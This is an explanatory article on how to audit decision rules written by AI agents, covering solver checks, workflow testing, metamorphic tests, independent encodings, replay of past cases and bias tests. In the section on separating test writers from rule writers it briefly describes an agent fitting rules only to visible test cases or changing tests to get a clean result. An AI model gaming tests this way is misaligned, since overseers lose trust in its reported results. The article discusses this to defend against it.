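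AWS writes that combining a model with Cedar Analysis significantly improves the accuracy of the rules, but it gives no figures to support this claim about its own product. The claim is plausible for errors that make a rule absurd, such as requiring a customer to be in two tiers at once. However, the solver would not catch a model writing $5,000 where the administrator had asked for $500, because the rule would still make sense. AWS could test the claim by having people write correct rules for a few hundred English requests, then counting how many of the model's drafts match them before and after the solver's corrections.

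A Cedar rule is also evaluated separately for each request, so a $500 limit does not stop an agent from paying the same customer $400 twice. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes another language, Dogwood, for rules that depend on earlier events in a session. Such a rule can require an approval before a transfer or keep a running total under a budget. The history covers only one session, so a customer who returned the next day would presumably start with a new total.

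### Decision tables inside workflows

Many organizations connect decision tables in a workflow, so that the result of one table determines the next step. The hardship plan becomes a small workflow once rule 5 runs after the others. A workflow can contain errors even when each of its tables is correct.

In *Automating Execution and Verification of BPMN+DMN Business Processes*, Della Penna and Melatti (2025) study workflows drawn in Business Process Model and Notation (BPMN), a standard kind of flow chart, with decision tables attached to some of the boxes. They write that the most common design tools, such as Camunda, detect only syntax errors. A step that no case can reach, or a process that never ends, goes unnoticed until somebody runs cases by hand.

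The running example is a parcel shipment. One table sets the vehicle, and a later one sets whose consent the shipment needs. A row in the later table requires the owner's consent if the vehicle is a car and the weight is above 6. If the first table never assigned a car to a parcel that heavy, the consent row could never apply, although nothing in its own table would look wrong. To find this with a solver, an auditor has to add the first table's logic to the row's formula, so that "vehicle" can take only the values the first table would give it.

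Earlier researchers converted a workflow and its tables into a Data Petri net, a mathematical model of steps and the data that pass between them, so that they could prove properties of the whole process. Della Penna and Melatti object that this method does not fully handle whole numbers and arithmetic, which most business rules contain. Their own tool, BDTransTest, translates the workflow into a Java program, tests it on many inputs chosen by guided random selection, and reports which boxes and arrows in the workflow diagram the tests reached.

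The Java program handles more kinds of workflow, but tests can miss errors that a proof would catch. If a tester drew 1,000 incomes at random in whole dollars between $0 and $10,000, the chance of drawing exactly $3,000 at least once would be only about 10%. A tester can improve the odds by choosing values at the limits stated in the rules. Tests that reach every box and arrow in the workflow can still miss the $3,000 case, because a household with $2,000 and another with $4,000 could together cover both sides of the income rule.

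The translation also affects which errors the tests can reveal. In the printed Java code, each table becomes a chain of "if" and "else if" statements that stops at the first matching row. If a case matches no row, the process fails, so a test that includes such a case reveals the gap. But if a case matches two rows that disagree, the program returns the first row's answer and continues. Every test would therefore run normally even if a table contained an overlap that its designer had not allowed.

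The tool also mishandles loops. When a workflow asks for the same input again, the tool reuses the earlier value. If a utility sends applicants back to correct their income, for example, the tool would test the process only with the uncorrected figure. Della Penna and Melatti plan to fix this.

### Dates with two possible answers

Programming libraries differ on whether one month after January 31 is the last day of February or March 1. With rounding down to the end of the month, adding two months at once can give a different date from adding one month twice. March 31 plus two months is May 31, but March 31 plus one month is April 30, and another month makes it May 30.

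Catala checks how a program handles impossible dates, such as February 31, by treating it as two programs, one that rounds these dates down and one that rounds them up, and looking for a case in which their results differ. Suppose customers could apply for the hardship plan within one month of a disconnection notice, and somebody with a notice dated January 31 applied on March 1. The application is late if the deadline is rounded down to the end of February, but on time if it is rounded up to March 1.

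Like AWS's comparison of an old and a new rule, the Catala analysis checks whether two versions disagree for any input, but it uses a different method. It follows ranges of possible dates through the program, so it can raise an alarm about a combination that never occurs. Its developers ran it on a Catala version of the French housing benefit rules and found several ambiguities.

A benefits program can contain dozens of date calculations, but rounding changes the result in only a few. The analysis finds those few so that the agency can ask for a ruling on them, which is a good use of a lawyer's time. Most static checks can only report that rules conflict with each other, while this one finds where the law itself allows two answers. It can do so because its designers knew in advance what form the ambiguity takes, and nobody has a comparable list of readings for terms such as "household" or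 "debt".

### Limits of the formulas

Solvers work best on rules made of comparisons, simple arithmetic and yes-or-no facts. Code in a general-purpose language such as Python is harder to check because it can contain loops, call other systems and change data, and AWS gives this as a reason for not using Python for its rules. Some arithmetic also causes problems, since no method can decide every formula that multiplies whole-number variables together. An organization that wants solver checks can avoid most of these problems by having its agent write the decision logic in a decision table or a language like Cedar, and keeping Python for tasks like fetching documents and sending letters.

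A solver treats a free-text condition, such as "the customer had good cause for missing a payment", as either true or false. It can prove that customers with good cause always keep their plan, but the formula does not cover how a clerk or a language model decides that a hospital stay is good cause and a lost letter is not.

The same goes for facts that look simple. Rule 2 depends on whether a household member is disabled. The solver covers both possibilities, but it can't detect when a person's file has the wrong one. Michigan's system did not register Marie Noon as disabled, so even correct logic applied to her file would have denied her Medicaid. Amazon's discount rules have a related weakness. The customer's tier comes from a signed login record that the agent can't alter, but the number of items comes from the agent's own request. If the agent entered 60 for an order of 6, a rule requiring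 at least 50 items would allow the discount.

The most serious limit is that the solver has nothing to compare the rules with. Somebody could supply it. The hardship policy, as a formula, is:

I ≤ 3000 ∧ (D ≤ 500 ∨ (s ∧ k < 2))

If an auditor asked the solver for a household that this formula accepts but the rules reject, it could immediately return the disabled household with one earlier default. But the utility's policy is written in English, so somebody has to translate it into the formula. If the agent that wrote the rules also writes the formula, it may misread the sentence about defaults the same way both times, and the solver will then find no disagreement between the rules and the formula.

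Models make mistakes at this stage. *VERINA* (2025), a set of programming tasks with formal specifications, gives an example where a model had to state which inputs a program should accept. One input, k, could be as large as the number of distinct items in a list. The model wrote "less than" instead of "less than or equal to", which excluded the valid case where k equals that number. This is the same kind of mistake as the hardship plan's $3,000 error, but here it is in the statement that was supposed to catch such errors. The evaluation detected it only because one test case had k at the maximum.

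A program can also pass verification even if its author said little about what it should do. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) examined programs that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote in Dafny, a language with a built-in checker that relies on an SMT solver. The study reproduced another team's method on a set of simple coding tasks. The checker accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those had no statement of what the result should be. Only 1.9% had a proof tied to a separately written specification.

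The rest were not necessarily wrong. Vempaty and colleagues point out that the checker still proved other things, such as that the programs finish. They also note that a useful requirement can be part of the program without referring to a separate specification. But they give a simple example of what can go wrong, in which a program should return the largest number in a list and the specification requires only that the answer is not negative. A program that always returns 0 passes, even for the list 5, 3, 7.

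In the researchers' own system, which by design ties every proof to a specification, between 11% and 15% of verified programs still failed tests withheld from the system. Checking whether a proof refers to the specification at all takes less than 10 milliseconds per component, so there is little reason to skip it. Checking whether the specification itself is right requires examples of correct and incorrect results, which somebody has to work out from the requirement.

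### What cheaper proofs change

Until recently, proving properties of general-purpose code took experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports a large change. Anthropic and a company called Theorem had Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where a test program feeds data into a library. They show that the compiled programs cannot crash or misuse memory on any input under 64 megabytes, within a model of one type of chip and the Linux operating system.

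The proofs total about 180 million lines, or roughly 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Nobody has to read them, because a small program called a kernel checks every step. Kleppmann (2025) had argued in *Prediction* that this makes proofs an ideal job for language models, because the checker will reject any nonsense a model writes and make it try again. He would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it.

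The main benefit for auditors is that the choice of programming language matters less. An eligibility program written in Python was poorly suited to proof in 2025, but it may soon be practical to prove that such a program always gives an answer, or that no household loses the plan because its income fell.

But Anthropic could start from existing requirements, because the libraries came with fuzz tests, which feed random data to a program and watch for crashes. Claude turned "did not crash on the inputs we tried" into "cannot crash on any input", a requirement that applies whatever a library is for. By contrast, a wrong decision by a business rule may not cause a crash, and a refusal sent to the wrong household looks like any other refusal. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) makes the same distinction for software in general, noting that logic bugs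 break the implicit rules for how a program should behave but rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

One part of the October work comes closer to checking a policy. OpenNET reports that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a common compression format, matches the format's published standard, RFC 1950. This meant turning a written document into a formal requirement, as checking a benefits regulation would. But few regulations have either of the standard's two advantages: engineers wrote it so that strangers could build compatible programs from it, and any mistake soon shows up as a file that will not open.

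Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, conclude that as proofs become easier to produce, specification and modelling become the hard part. They write for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in that conclusion, but recent mathematics supports it. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) explains why readers of AI-written Lean code should run some tests before relying on it. In a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on Mastodon, the post counts about 38 of 290 results whose code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did. In one case the code instead proves an impressive corollary from the paper.

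A manager who hears that an agent's rules are "formally verified" should ask which statement the agent proved, and read it. This is easier for a rule set than for a mathematics paper, because the statement may be a single line about incomes and debts.

A faithful translation of mathematical prose has to resolve its ambiguities. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) prove that this is even harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, which no computer can do in general. They also argue that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, doesn't match the written one. Their theorem concerns a method that would work for every possible text, whereas a utility needs to settle only three sentences and can ask the managers who wrote them. The theorem is a better argument against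 trusting an automatic translator that never asks anyone what the text means.

Organizations can also get something out of a solver without formalizing a whole policy, by stating what an edit should change. Suppose the utility raises its income limit from $3,000 to $3,200 and tells the agent to update the rules. Only households with incomes from $3,000 to $3,200 should see a different result. The auditor asks the solver for any other household whose outcome changes:

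(old outcome ≠ new outcome) ∧ (I < 3000 ∨ I > 3200)

A manager can check the formula in a minute because it restates the instruction the agent received. If the agent has also altered the debt limit or dropped the disability exception, the solver will print a household that shows the change. If the solver finds no such household, the rules treat households outside the range the instruction covers exactly as before, including the disabled household, which still loses the plan after a single default.

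## Testing rules against the policy they are meant to carry out

The agent's rules turn down a disabled household with an income of $2,500 a month, a debt of $700 and one earlier default, although it qualifies under the hardship policy. Checks on the logic alone don't detect this error, so an auditor has to run cases and compare the results with the policy, which requires somebody to know the right answer for each case.

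Working out the right answer for a test case takes a minute under a three-sentence policy, but a tax return can take an expert hours, and a second expert may disagree. Software testers call this the oracle problem, where an oracle is whatever supplies the right answer. *Metamorphic Testing and Debugging of Tax Preparation Software* (2022) considers expert answers for enough tax returns too expensive to be practical, because so much depends on the individual taxpayer. An auditor can limit expert review to a few well-chosen cases, or look for evidence that doesn't require an expert's answer to every case.

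### Cases worked out by experts

An expert's time is best spent on cases where misreading the policy would change the result, and most of these involve thresholds or exceptions. The auditor tests one case at each limit in the policy and one just past it. For each exception, the auditor tests cases where it applies and cases where it doesn't, and tests each count up to and including any number the policy mentions. The hardship plan needs only a handful of cases, assuming the engine stops at the first matching rule.

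| Income | Debt | Disabled member | Earlier defaults | Policy | Agent's rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3,000 | $300 | no | 0 | qualifies | no rule applies |
| $3,001 | $300 | no | 0 | does not qualify | deny |
| $2,500 | $500 | no | 0 | qualifies | approve |
| $2,500 | $501 | no | 0 | does not qualify | deny |
| $2,500 | $700 | yes | 0 | qualifies | approve |
| $2,500 | $700 | yes | 1 | qualifies | deny |
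| $2,500 | $700 | yes | 2 | does not qualify | deny |

The first row shows the gap at $3,000, which a solver would also find. The sixth row shows the wrong default count, and only the policy column reveals it.

A random sample of cases from the customer files would probably miss this error. If one applicant in 200 is a disabled household with a high debt and exactly one default, a random sample of 100 has about a 61% chance of including no such household.

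The table still leaves out some combinations. For example, the rules also wrongly refuse a disabled household with a $700 debt and an income of exactly $3,000. Three incomes, three debts, two disability statuses and zero to two defaults make 54 combinations, which a member of staff could work through in a day. A policy with ten conditions and three values for each would have 59,049, so the expert has to choose which ones to test. The policy's wording is the best guide, because two conditions that appear in the same sentence usually affect each other.

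Experts should write down their answers, and the steps that led to them, before they see what the rules do. For the household in the sixth row, the expert would record that it passes the income test, fails the debt test and keeps the disability exception. If the software also reports its steps, the auditor can see at once that they differ from the expert's on the exception. Lawyers can read the same text differently, as the Australian copyright experiment by Witt and colleagues showed, so a second expert should answer the difficult cases separately.

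Some public bodies already have test sets like this. Bae notes that lawyers wrote private test cases for the French tax administration, and that Mlang, a program that runs the administration's tax code, passed all 476 usable cases for 2018.

### Metamorphic tests

A metamorphic test compares the outcomes of two related cases, so the auditor doesn't need to know the correct outcome for either. For example, US tax law gives blind people a larger standard deduction, so if two taxpayers differ only in that one is blind, a program that charges the blind taxpayer more has a bug. Where the law forbids a difference in treatment, an auditor can change only the protected characteristic and check that the outcome stays the same.

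The tester has to state the relation carefully. *An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software* (Gogani-Khiabani, Saha and colleagues, 2025) states the blindness relation correctly in words, as "less than or equal to", but its formula requires the blind taxpayer to owe strictly less. A correct program would fail that test when neither taxpayer has any income, because both owe nothing.

For the hardship plan, an obvious relation is that higher income, all else equal, must never turn a denial into an approval. Let A(I, D, s, k) be 1 if the rules approve a household with income I, debt D, disability status s and k earlier defaults, and 0 if they don't. The relation is:

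I₂ > I₁ ⟹ A(I₂, D, s, k) ≤ A(I₁, D, s, k)

This would catch some serious mistakes. Suppose an agent split the plan into income bands and omitted the band from $1,000 to $2,000. The rules would deny a household with $1,500 and approve an otherwise identical one with $2,500, which breaks the relation.

But the test misses the error in rule 2. The rules deny the disabled household with one default at $2,500, $2,600, and $3,500, so no denial becomes an approval. Testing more cases would not help, because only rules 1 and 2 approve anyone and both require an income under $3,000, so raising a household's income can never make it pass. The rule set therefore satisfies the relation for every possible household, even though it denies some people who qualify.

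Other relations do no better unless they contain the detail that the agent got wrong.

| Relation, all else equal | Does the error in rule 2 break it? |
|---|---|
| Higher income never turns a denial into an approval | No |
| Another default never turns a denial into an approval | No |
| A disabled member never turns an approval into a denial | No |
| A first default never changes the result | Yes |

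Anyone who knows roughly what a hardship plan is for could write the first three relations. To write the last one, the tester has to read the sentence about defaults and get the number right. A tester who misread the sentence the way the agent did would not write that relation.

An auditor can get around this by finding where the outcome changes, without predicting it. For example, the auditor tests the rules on the same disabled household with zero, one, two and three earlier defaults, finds that approval turns into denial at the first default, and asks a manager whether that is right. The manager needs to check only one sentence of the policy. The same method works for income and debt, and produces a short list of thresholds to compare with the policy text.

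Even common-sense relations can be wrong for a particular law. The US Earned Income Tax Credit supports people who work, and at low incomes it grows as earnings rise. A tester who assumed that a higher income never increases a benefit would report a correct program as faulty.

### AI agents that test their own tax code

Gogani-Khiabani and colleagues built Synedrion, a team of five AI agents that translates US tax documents into Python. A tax expert agent turns the documents into structured data and writes a specification for each function the program needs. One coder agent writes the code and a senior coder agent reviews it. If the senior coder finds a fault, a second coder agent writes a new version. A metamorphic agent then tests the program and sends any failures to the senior coder for repair.

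The simplest tests check the direction of a change, for example that tax never falls as income rises. A program that taxes everything at a flat 12% would pass this test because its tax still rises with income, even though it charges $2,400 on an income of $20,000 when the correct tax is $2,168. So the metamorphic agent also compares rates of change across three cases, a method that Gogani-Khiabani and colleagues call higher-order metamorphic testing.

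In their example, the rate rises from 12% to 22% at an income of $40,525. The agent chooses incomes of $35,000, $40,525 and $48,000. Between the first two, each extra dollar should add 12 cents of tax. Between the first and the third, it should add nearly 18 cents on average:

(0.12 × 5,525 + 0.22 × 7,475) ÷ 13,000 ≈ 0.178

The test requires the second rate to be higher than the first. A flat-rate program gives the same rate twice, so it fails, and the agent passes the three incomes to the senior coder as a counterexample. However, a program that charged 24% above the boundary would pass. (Another formula in the paper is meant to reject flat rates but doesn't. It requires two rates to differ by less than 0.12, and with a flat tax they differ by zero.)

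A sample report in the paper concerns a credit for education costs, which covers all of the first $2,000 and a quarter of the next $2,000. The tax should therefore fall by $1,000 when expenses rise from $1,000 to $2,000, and by $250 when they rise from $2,000 to $3,000. The program under test cut the tax by $1,200 both times. The metamorphic agent reported that the rate should have dropped after $2,000. It did not mention that a credit of $1,200 on $1,000 of spending is impossible under this law. A program that cut the tax by $1,200 and then by $300 could have passed.

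The study used six tasks, from basic tax brackets to payments from retirement plans. For each setup, the researchers generated ten programs and ran them on test cases. These are the results for the retirement task, the hardest of the six.

| Setup | Tests passed by the worst of ten programs | Average |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 9% | 14% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone | 15% | 31% |
| GPT-4o-mini agents, no metamorphic tests | 45% | 62% |
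| The same, with simple metamorphic tests | 55% | 68% |
| The same, with higher-order tests | 69% | 75% |

The small model was already ahead of the larger ones without metamorphic tests because of how the agents divided the work, though the abstract's comparison of 45% with 9% and 15% could suggest that the tests made the difference. Gogani-Khiabani and colleagues give much of the credit to the tax expert agent. In one of the middle tasks, the best GPT-4o-mini program improved from 12% to 97% once the expert joined. But the senior coder joined at the same time, so the comparison can't separate their contributions.

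On the retirement task, metamorphic testing raised the number of tokens used from 111,081 to 450,134. This fourfold increase is reasonable for a rule set that will decide thousands of cases, but the GPT-4o-mini programs still failed a quarter of the tests on average. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet in all the roles, the programs passed 95% of the tests on average.

Gogani-Khiabani and colleagues took the expected answers from a program they wrote by hand for tax year 2021. They used a solver to find test cases that followed the program's branches, so an exception missing from the program would have no branch and probably no test. They checked the program at the thresholds and against other tax software, and they acknowledge that it may contain errors. Bae adds that the researchers never examine whether a metamorphic relation reflects just one possible reading of the law.

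All of these models date from 2024, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with current ones. The closest later work, *Law And Order* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2026), uses newer models to translate US tax forms and their instructions into code. It checks the code against completed tax returns instead of using metamorphic tests. Because each box on a tax form has its own correct value, the system can have the model rewrite only the function for a box that is wrong. It repeats this until every box in the practice returns is right. The final test uses returns that accountants wrote separately and that the system had no access to.

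| Model | Returns fully correct, code written in one pass | After repair of the whole program | After repair box by box |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 (medium) | 17.5% | 37.5% | 95% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52.5% | 95% | 85% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55% | 92.5% | 72.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 62.5% | 95% | 85% |

Han and colleagues summarize their result as 100% against 66% for the most advanced model. The 66% is GPT-6 with web search filling in returns itself, without writing a program. When it wrote code in one pass, it already got 95% right. Repairing box by box also did worse than ordinary repair for three of the five models in the table, so it can't be the main reason for the improvement. The clear finding is that running the code and fixing what fails helps a great deal. (The percentages don't fit the 51 test returns the paper describes. They look like fractions of 40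 returns for the programs and 50 for the direct calculations, so comparisons between the two groups are rough.)

In a long form, a low error rate per box can also produce many wrong returns, because one wrong box makes the whole return wrong. Fable 5.1's first attempt got 93.9% of the boxes right but only 55% of the returns. An organization that reports how many of its rules are correct should also report how many people get the right decision.

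These results are encouraging for tax forms, whose instructions are written for ordinary taxpayers and need less interpretation than a statute. They also depend on completed practice returns, which came from OpenTaxSolver, a free tax program. Gogani-Khiabani and colleagues mention that the program once misapplied the eligibility rules for the Earned Income Tax Credit. A system that repairs its code until it matches such returns will copy any mistakes in them.

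### Keeping the test writer apart from the rule writer

If the agent that wrote rule 2 also writes the tests, it may repeat its misreading, as it could when writing a formula for a solver. The test would then list denial as the correct result for the household with one default, and the rules would pass. Such a test can still catch a typing mistake.

An agent that can see the expected answers could also write rules that fit only the test cases. For example, it could add a rule that approves households with an income of exactly $2,500, a debt of exactly $700 and one default. The rule would pass the test but leave a household with a debt of $701 without the plan. Han and colleagues guard against this by keeping their final test returns out of the repair process.

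In PolicyEngine, the test creator never sees the code, and the rules engineer never sees the expected results. Both work from the same official documents, and only a reviewer sees everything, after they have finished. A later version added one agent that sets up separate working copies of the project, another that enforces the isolation, and a third that generates test cases at the edges of the rules.

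PolicyEngine overstates the case when it says this arrangement ensures accuracy. If the document collector picks up last year's income limit, the test and the rule will both use it. The test creator and the rules engineer also both run on Anthropic's Claude. If Claude misreads a sentence when it writes the rule, it may misread it again when it writes the test. PolicyEngine gives no figures for how many errors the separation catches, although it could find out by planting known mistakes in a copy of its rules and counting how many tests fail.

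The isolation also has to end when a test fails, because somebody must look at both the test and the code to decide which one is wrong. An agent working only toward a clean result could change either, so a person should compare each repair with the policy. This may be most of the work, since PolicyEngine describes encoding as fast and review and debugging as the bottleneck.

### Comparing independent encodings

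A second person or agent can encode the whole policy separately instead of writing tests. The auditor then runs both rule sets on the same cases and examines every disagreement. Nobody needs to know the right answers in advance, and the expert has to settle only the disagreements.

If the rules are formal, a solver can find those cases automatically. Bae mentions work by Vernie and Grabmair (2026), who used a solver to find the inputs for which AI-written versions of EU provisions give different results. This is more thorough than testing the rules on a list of households, which did not reveal that an exception was missing from OpenFisca's family-benefits code.

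The comparison can also expose ambiguities, such as the meaning of "debt" in the hardship policy. If one encoder connects the rule to the billing system and the other to a credit report, the two versions will give different results for thousands of customers, and the managers will have to choose between them.

This method catches more errors when the encoders make different mistakes. Suppose each misreads 10% of the clauses in a policy. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will misread only 1% of the clauses, so the comparison will reveal at least nine in ten of the first encoder's errors. But if the second encoder repeats half of the first one's errors, the comparison will miss that half.

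AI models often make the same mistakes, even when they come from different companies. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing among the wrong answers. Models from the same company agreed more often when both were wrong, and so did more accurate models, which weakens the case for expecting better models to check each other better.

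Random guessing is a low baseline, though, because multiple-choice questions often include one especially tempting wrong answer that two independent students might both choose. Policies contain tempting misreadings too, so the comparison is still relevant, but the 60% figure can't be applied to rule writing.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found similar results for predictions. It compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, where 1 means the errors rise and fall together exactly. For human forecasters, the paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3. Some of the overlap is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. But that is also true of human forecasters, whose errors are much less alike.

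Neither study had models translate policies, and no one seems to have measured how often two current models misread the same clause in the same way. Until someone does, an organization should treat agreement between two models as weak evidence. Using models from different companies probably helps a little. It would probably help more to have a staff member encode the exceptions without seeing the agent's version, which for the hardship plan would mean encoding two sentences.

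Asking one model to grade another's rules is also risky. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overestimates the accuracy of models less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same answer.

### Replaying past decisions

An organization that has made the same kind of decision for years can run the new rules on its old cases and see where the results differ. This takes little effort, and it tests the rules on real cases with odd combinations of facts, using answers that didn't come from whoever wrote the new rules. However, the old decisions may be wrong.

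If the utility's clerks have always refused disabled households after one default, rule 2 will match the records perfectly. A correct rule would not, so a manager who looked only at the match rate would prefer the wrong one. The agent might have taken its misreading from those records. Similarly, a test that replayed Tennessee's Medicaid terminations would have scored new software higher for repeating the old system's errors.

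Bae's study of South Korean company status shows that a replay can settle only some questions about a rule. A transitional provision protected some firms' small-business status until March 2018. It can be read as giving them a three-year grace period after that date or as ending their status immediately. Bae encoded the second reading. The two readings give different answers for 189 of the yearly company records, and the companies' own disclosures matched Bae's reading in 130 of them.

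That is useful evidence about practice, but the companies in the other 59 records reported the opposite, and a court could agree with them. The disclosures are also the companies' own statements, not official rulings, and Bae accepts that they don't settle the question.

Checking against records can still reveal that a test is too favorable. Bae had four models write the Korean rules and compared ways of choosing which legal provisions to give them. When graded against Bae's own encoding, programs scored better if the models had been given the provisions Bae considered relevant. For three of the models, this advantage was smaller when the programs were graded against the disclosures. Bae calls this analysis exploratory and notes that part of the difference follows from how the comparison works. But an organization that grades its agent only against rules its own staff wrote faces the same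 problem.

A replay of old cases should also use the rules that applied at the time. Bae found that applying the previous year's law to a set of US tax returns changed the tax by at least 1% on half of them. If the utility raised its debt limit in July, a replay should use the old limit for applications made in June. Otherwise the auditor will spend time investigating differences caused only by the new limit.

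Decisions that require judgment are even harder to replay. German hospitals must meet a minimum volume for certain treatments, but insurers can let a hospital below the threshold continue, depending on whether they have "justified substantial doubts" about it. Bae found that over four years of decisions, the share of hospitals below the threshold that were allowed to continue rose from 34% to 64%. A fixed rule that matched the early decisions would disagree with many of the later ones, and the mismatch wouldn't show which decisions were right.

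A replay is therefore more useful for finding cases for people to examine than for producing a score. Suppose the utility reruns 10,000 applications and gets a different answer for 200. Staff can group the 200 by the rule that decided them, and may find that most come from two or three conditions. Each group needs only one decision about what the policy means. Where a customer appealed and won, the appeal result is usually a better answer than the original decision, because somebody reviewed the case again.

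Staff should also check some of the 9,800 cases where the old and new answers agree, since both could be wrong. If they check 100 at random and find no mistakes, the error rate among the matching cases could still plausibly be as high as 3%, or about 290 households. A random sample could easily miss the disabled households with one default, so the auditor should pull those files separately.

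## Rules that openly use protected characteristics

An auditor can test whether a rule set treats people differently because of a protected characteristic by changing only that characteristic in a case and checking whether the outcome changes. AI-written rules often fail this test. *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code* (Rabbi, Ling and colleagues, 2026) reports that 60.58% of the runnable programs from the worst of four models failed, although nobody had asked the model to consider race, sex or any similar trait. A rule can fail the test without being faulty. The hardship plan's rule 2 fails because it favours disabled households, as the utility's policy requires.

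### Changing one characteristic at a time

Let p be the protected characteristic and x all the other facts of a case. A rule set f fails the paired-case test if, for some x and two values of the characteristic, p and p′:

f(x, p) ≠ f(x, p′)

This is a kind of metamorphic test.

One of the tasks that Rabbi and colleagues set was to write a function that picks people suited to being journalists. The model could use each person's degree subject, communication skills, gender, religion and other traits. In the paper's example of a biased result, the generated code amounts to two rules:

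1. Accept if gender is not "transgender" and the degree subject is journalism.
2. Reject everyone else.

The researchers' testing program creates profiles of people who differ only in gender and compares the results. These rules fail the test because they accept a man and a woman with journalism degrees but reject a transgender person with the same degree.

The test can miss the problem if the auditor tries the wrong people. The rules reject every communication graduate, so a test that used only communication graduates would find nothing. A test that compared only men with women would also find nothing. *Beyond the Binary Gender Bias in LLM Evaluated Insurance Claims* (2026) describes an experiment in which six models judged 1,388 vehicle claims. When the models had full information, none showed a statistically significant gap between men and women. Nearly all the bias involved claimants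 who were non-binary or whose gender was not specified. An auditor should therefore try every value a field can hold, including a blank.

For rules as simple as the hardship plan's, an SMT solver can run this test on every case at once. To test the plan for disability, the auditor asks whether any household satisfies:

A(I, D, 1, k) ≠ A(I, D, 0, k)

As before, A is 1 for an approval and 0 for a denial, and the third value is 1 if a household member is disabled. The solver would print an example and could then prove that every such household has an income under $3,000, a debt over $500 and no earlier default.

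Rabbi and colleagues write that their test doesn't cover combinations of traits, such as a rule against married women. A search of every case does. Suppose a married woman and an otherwise identical unmarried man get different outcomes. If the auditor changes only the sex and then only the marital status, the outcome must change in at least one of those steps.

### Reading the rules for conditions that mention a trait

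An auditor can also search the text of the rules for protected characteristics, which finds conditions even if no test case reaches them. Du, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *FairCoder*, wrote a program that searches generated code for conditions that give one group more points than another. It agreed with human annotators 96% of the time.

An auditor who reads the rules can miss a protected characteristic that isn't named. A customer database might store age bands under a name like "segment 4", or the rules might use a score that another program calculated from age. Reading can also raise false alarms, because some mentions of a characteristic don't affect the outcome. For example, a table might have separate rows for men and women that lead to the same decision.

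Language models can do some of this reading. *A Framework for Identifying, Categorizing, and Explaining Bias in AI-Generated Code* (Basha, Ribeiro and Rodríguez-Pérez, 2026) tested models on Python code that people had labeled for bias. Google's Gemini found 95.7% of the biased code, and 84.0% of its warnings were right. The best open model, qwen3-coder, found about four-fifths of the biased code, and just over two-thirds of its warnings were right.

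With a decision table, it makes sense to use both methods. The auditor first lists every input and finds out where its values come from, then runs pairs of cases on each input that records a protected characteristic. If the rules have no access to a person's race, even through another system, they can't openly use it. Neither method will detect a proxy, because a rule that uses one contains no protected characteristic to find or change.

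### What the high failure rates count

Rabbi and colleagues built SocialBias-Bench, a set of 343 programming tasks covering social benefits, university awards, staff benefits, health programs, licences, hobbies and occupations. They had each model write five programs per task and tested for seven traits. The table shows the percentage of runnable programs that failed the test, overall and for five of the traits.

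| Model | Any trait | Gender | Race | Age | Employment status | Education |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 60.58 | 20.93 | 19.42 | 31.25 | 33.24 | 34.64 |
| codechat-bison | 40.06 | 14.69 | 10.44 | 21.81 | 10.44 | 11.55 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 36.33 | 5.25 | 4.31 | 14.69 | 22.74 | 17.84 |
| CodeLlama 70B | 28.34 | 10.90 | 7.81 | 10.50 | 17.49 | 13.94 |

All four models are several generations old. The other two traits are religion and marital status.

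The overall figures include traits that are often lawful criteria. An employer can require a nursing degree, and an unemployment benefit has to depend on whether someone is out of work. US discrimination law generally doesn't protect education or employment status. Claude 3 Haiku's programs failed five times as often on employment status as on race. The figures for race and gender are much better evidence of discrimination, and even 4% would be alarming in a system that decides who gets a benefit.

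The benchmark lists age as a relevant input for licences, employee status for social benefits and education for occupations, but it also seems to list all three as sensitive. Unless the researchers stopped treating these traits as sensitive in those tasks, the benchmark would have counted a program as biased for setting a minimum age for a driving licence.

The tasks also differ from those of an agent that has a policy to follow. A model told only to select suitable journalists has to invent the criteria, and its prompt includes the sensitive fields alongside fairly few other fields.

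Bui, Heilmann and colleagues (2026), in *From If-Statements to ML Pipelines*, tested how the number of available fields affects a model's use of sensitive ones. They asked Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to write if-statements that predict a community's crime rate. The model used the sensitive fields, race and foreign birth, 90% of the time when there were five ordinary fields to choose from, but only 20% of the time when there were 90 ordinary fields. An organization's database may have hundreds of fields, so the high rates in these experiments may overstate the risk there.

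That reassurance doesn't extend to machine learning. When Bui and colleagues asked for a program that learns from past data, Llama still used the sensitive fields 93% of the time, even with 90 other fields available. Across ten models and seven prediction tasks, sensitive fields appeared in 87.7% of the machine-learning programs and 59.2% of the if-statements. Llama's machine-learning programs used 89.1% of the sensitive fields but only 11.0% of irrelevant ones such as favourite colour, so the models weren't just using every field they were offered. An organization that wants explicit rules should therefore ask for them, or the agent may build a machine-learning program, which is harder to read and more likely to use these traits.

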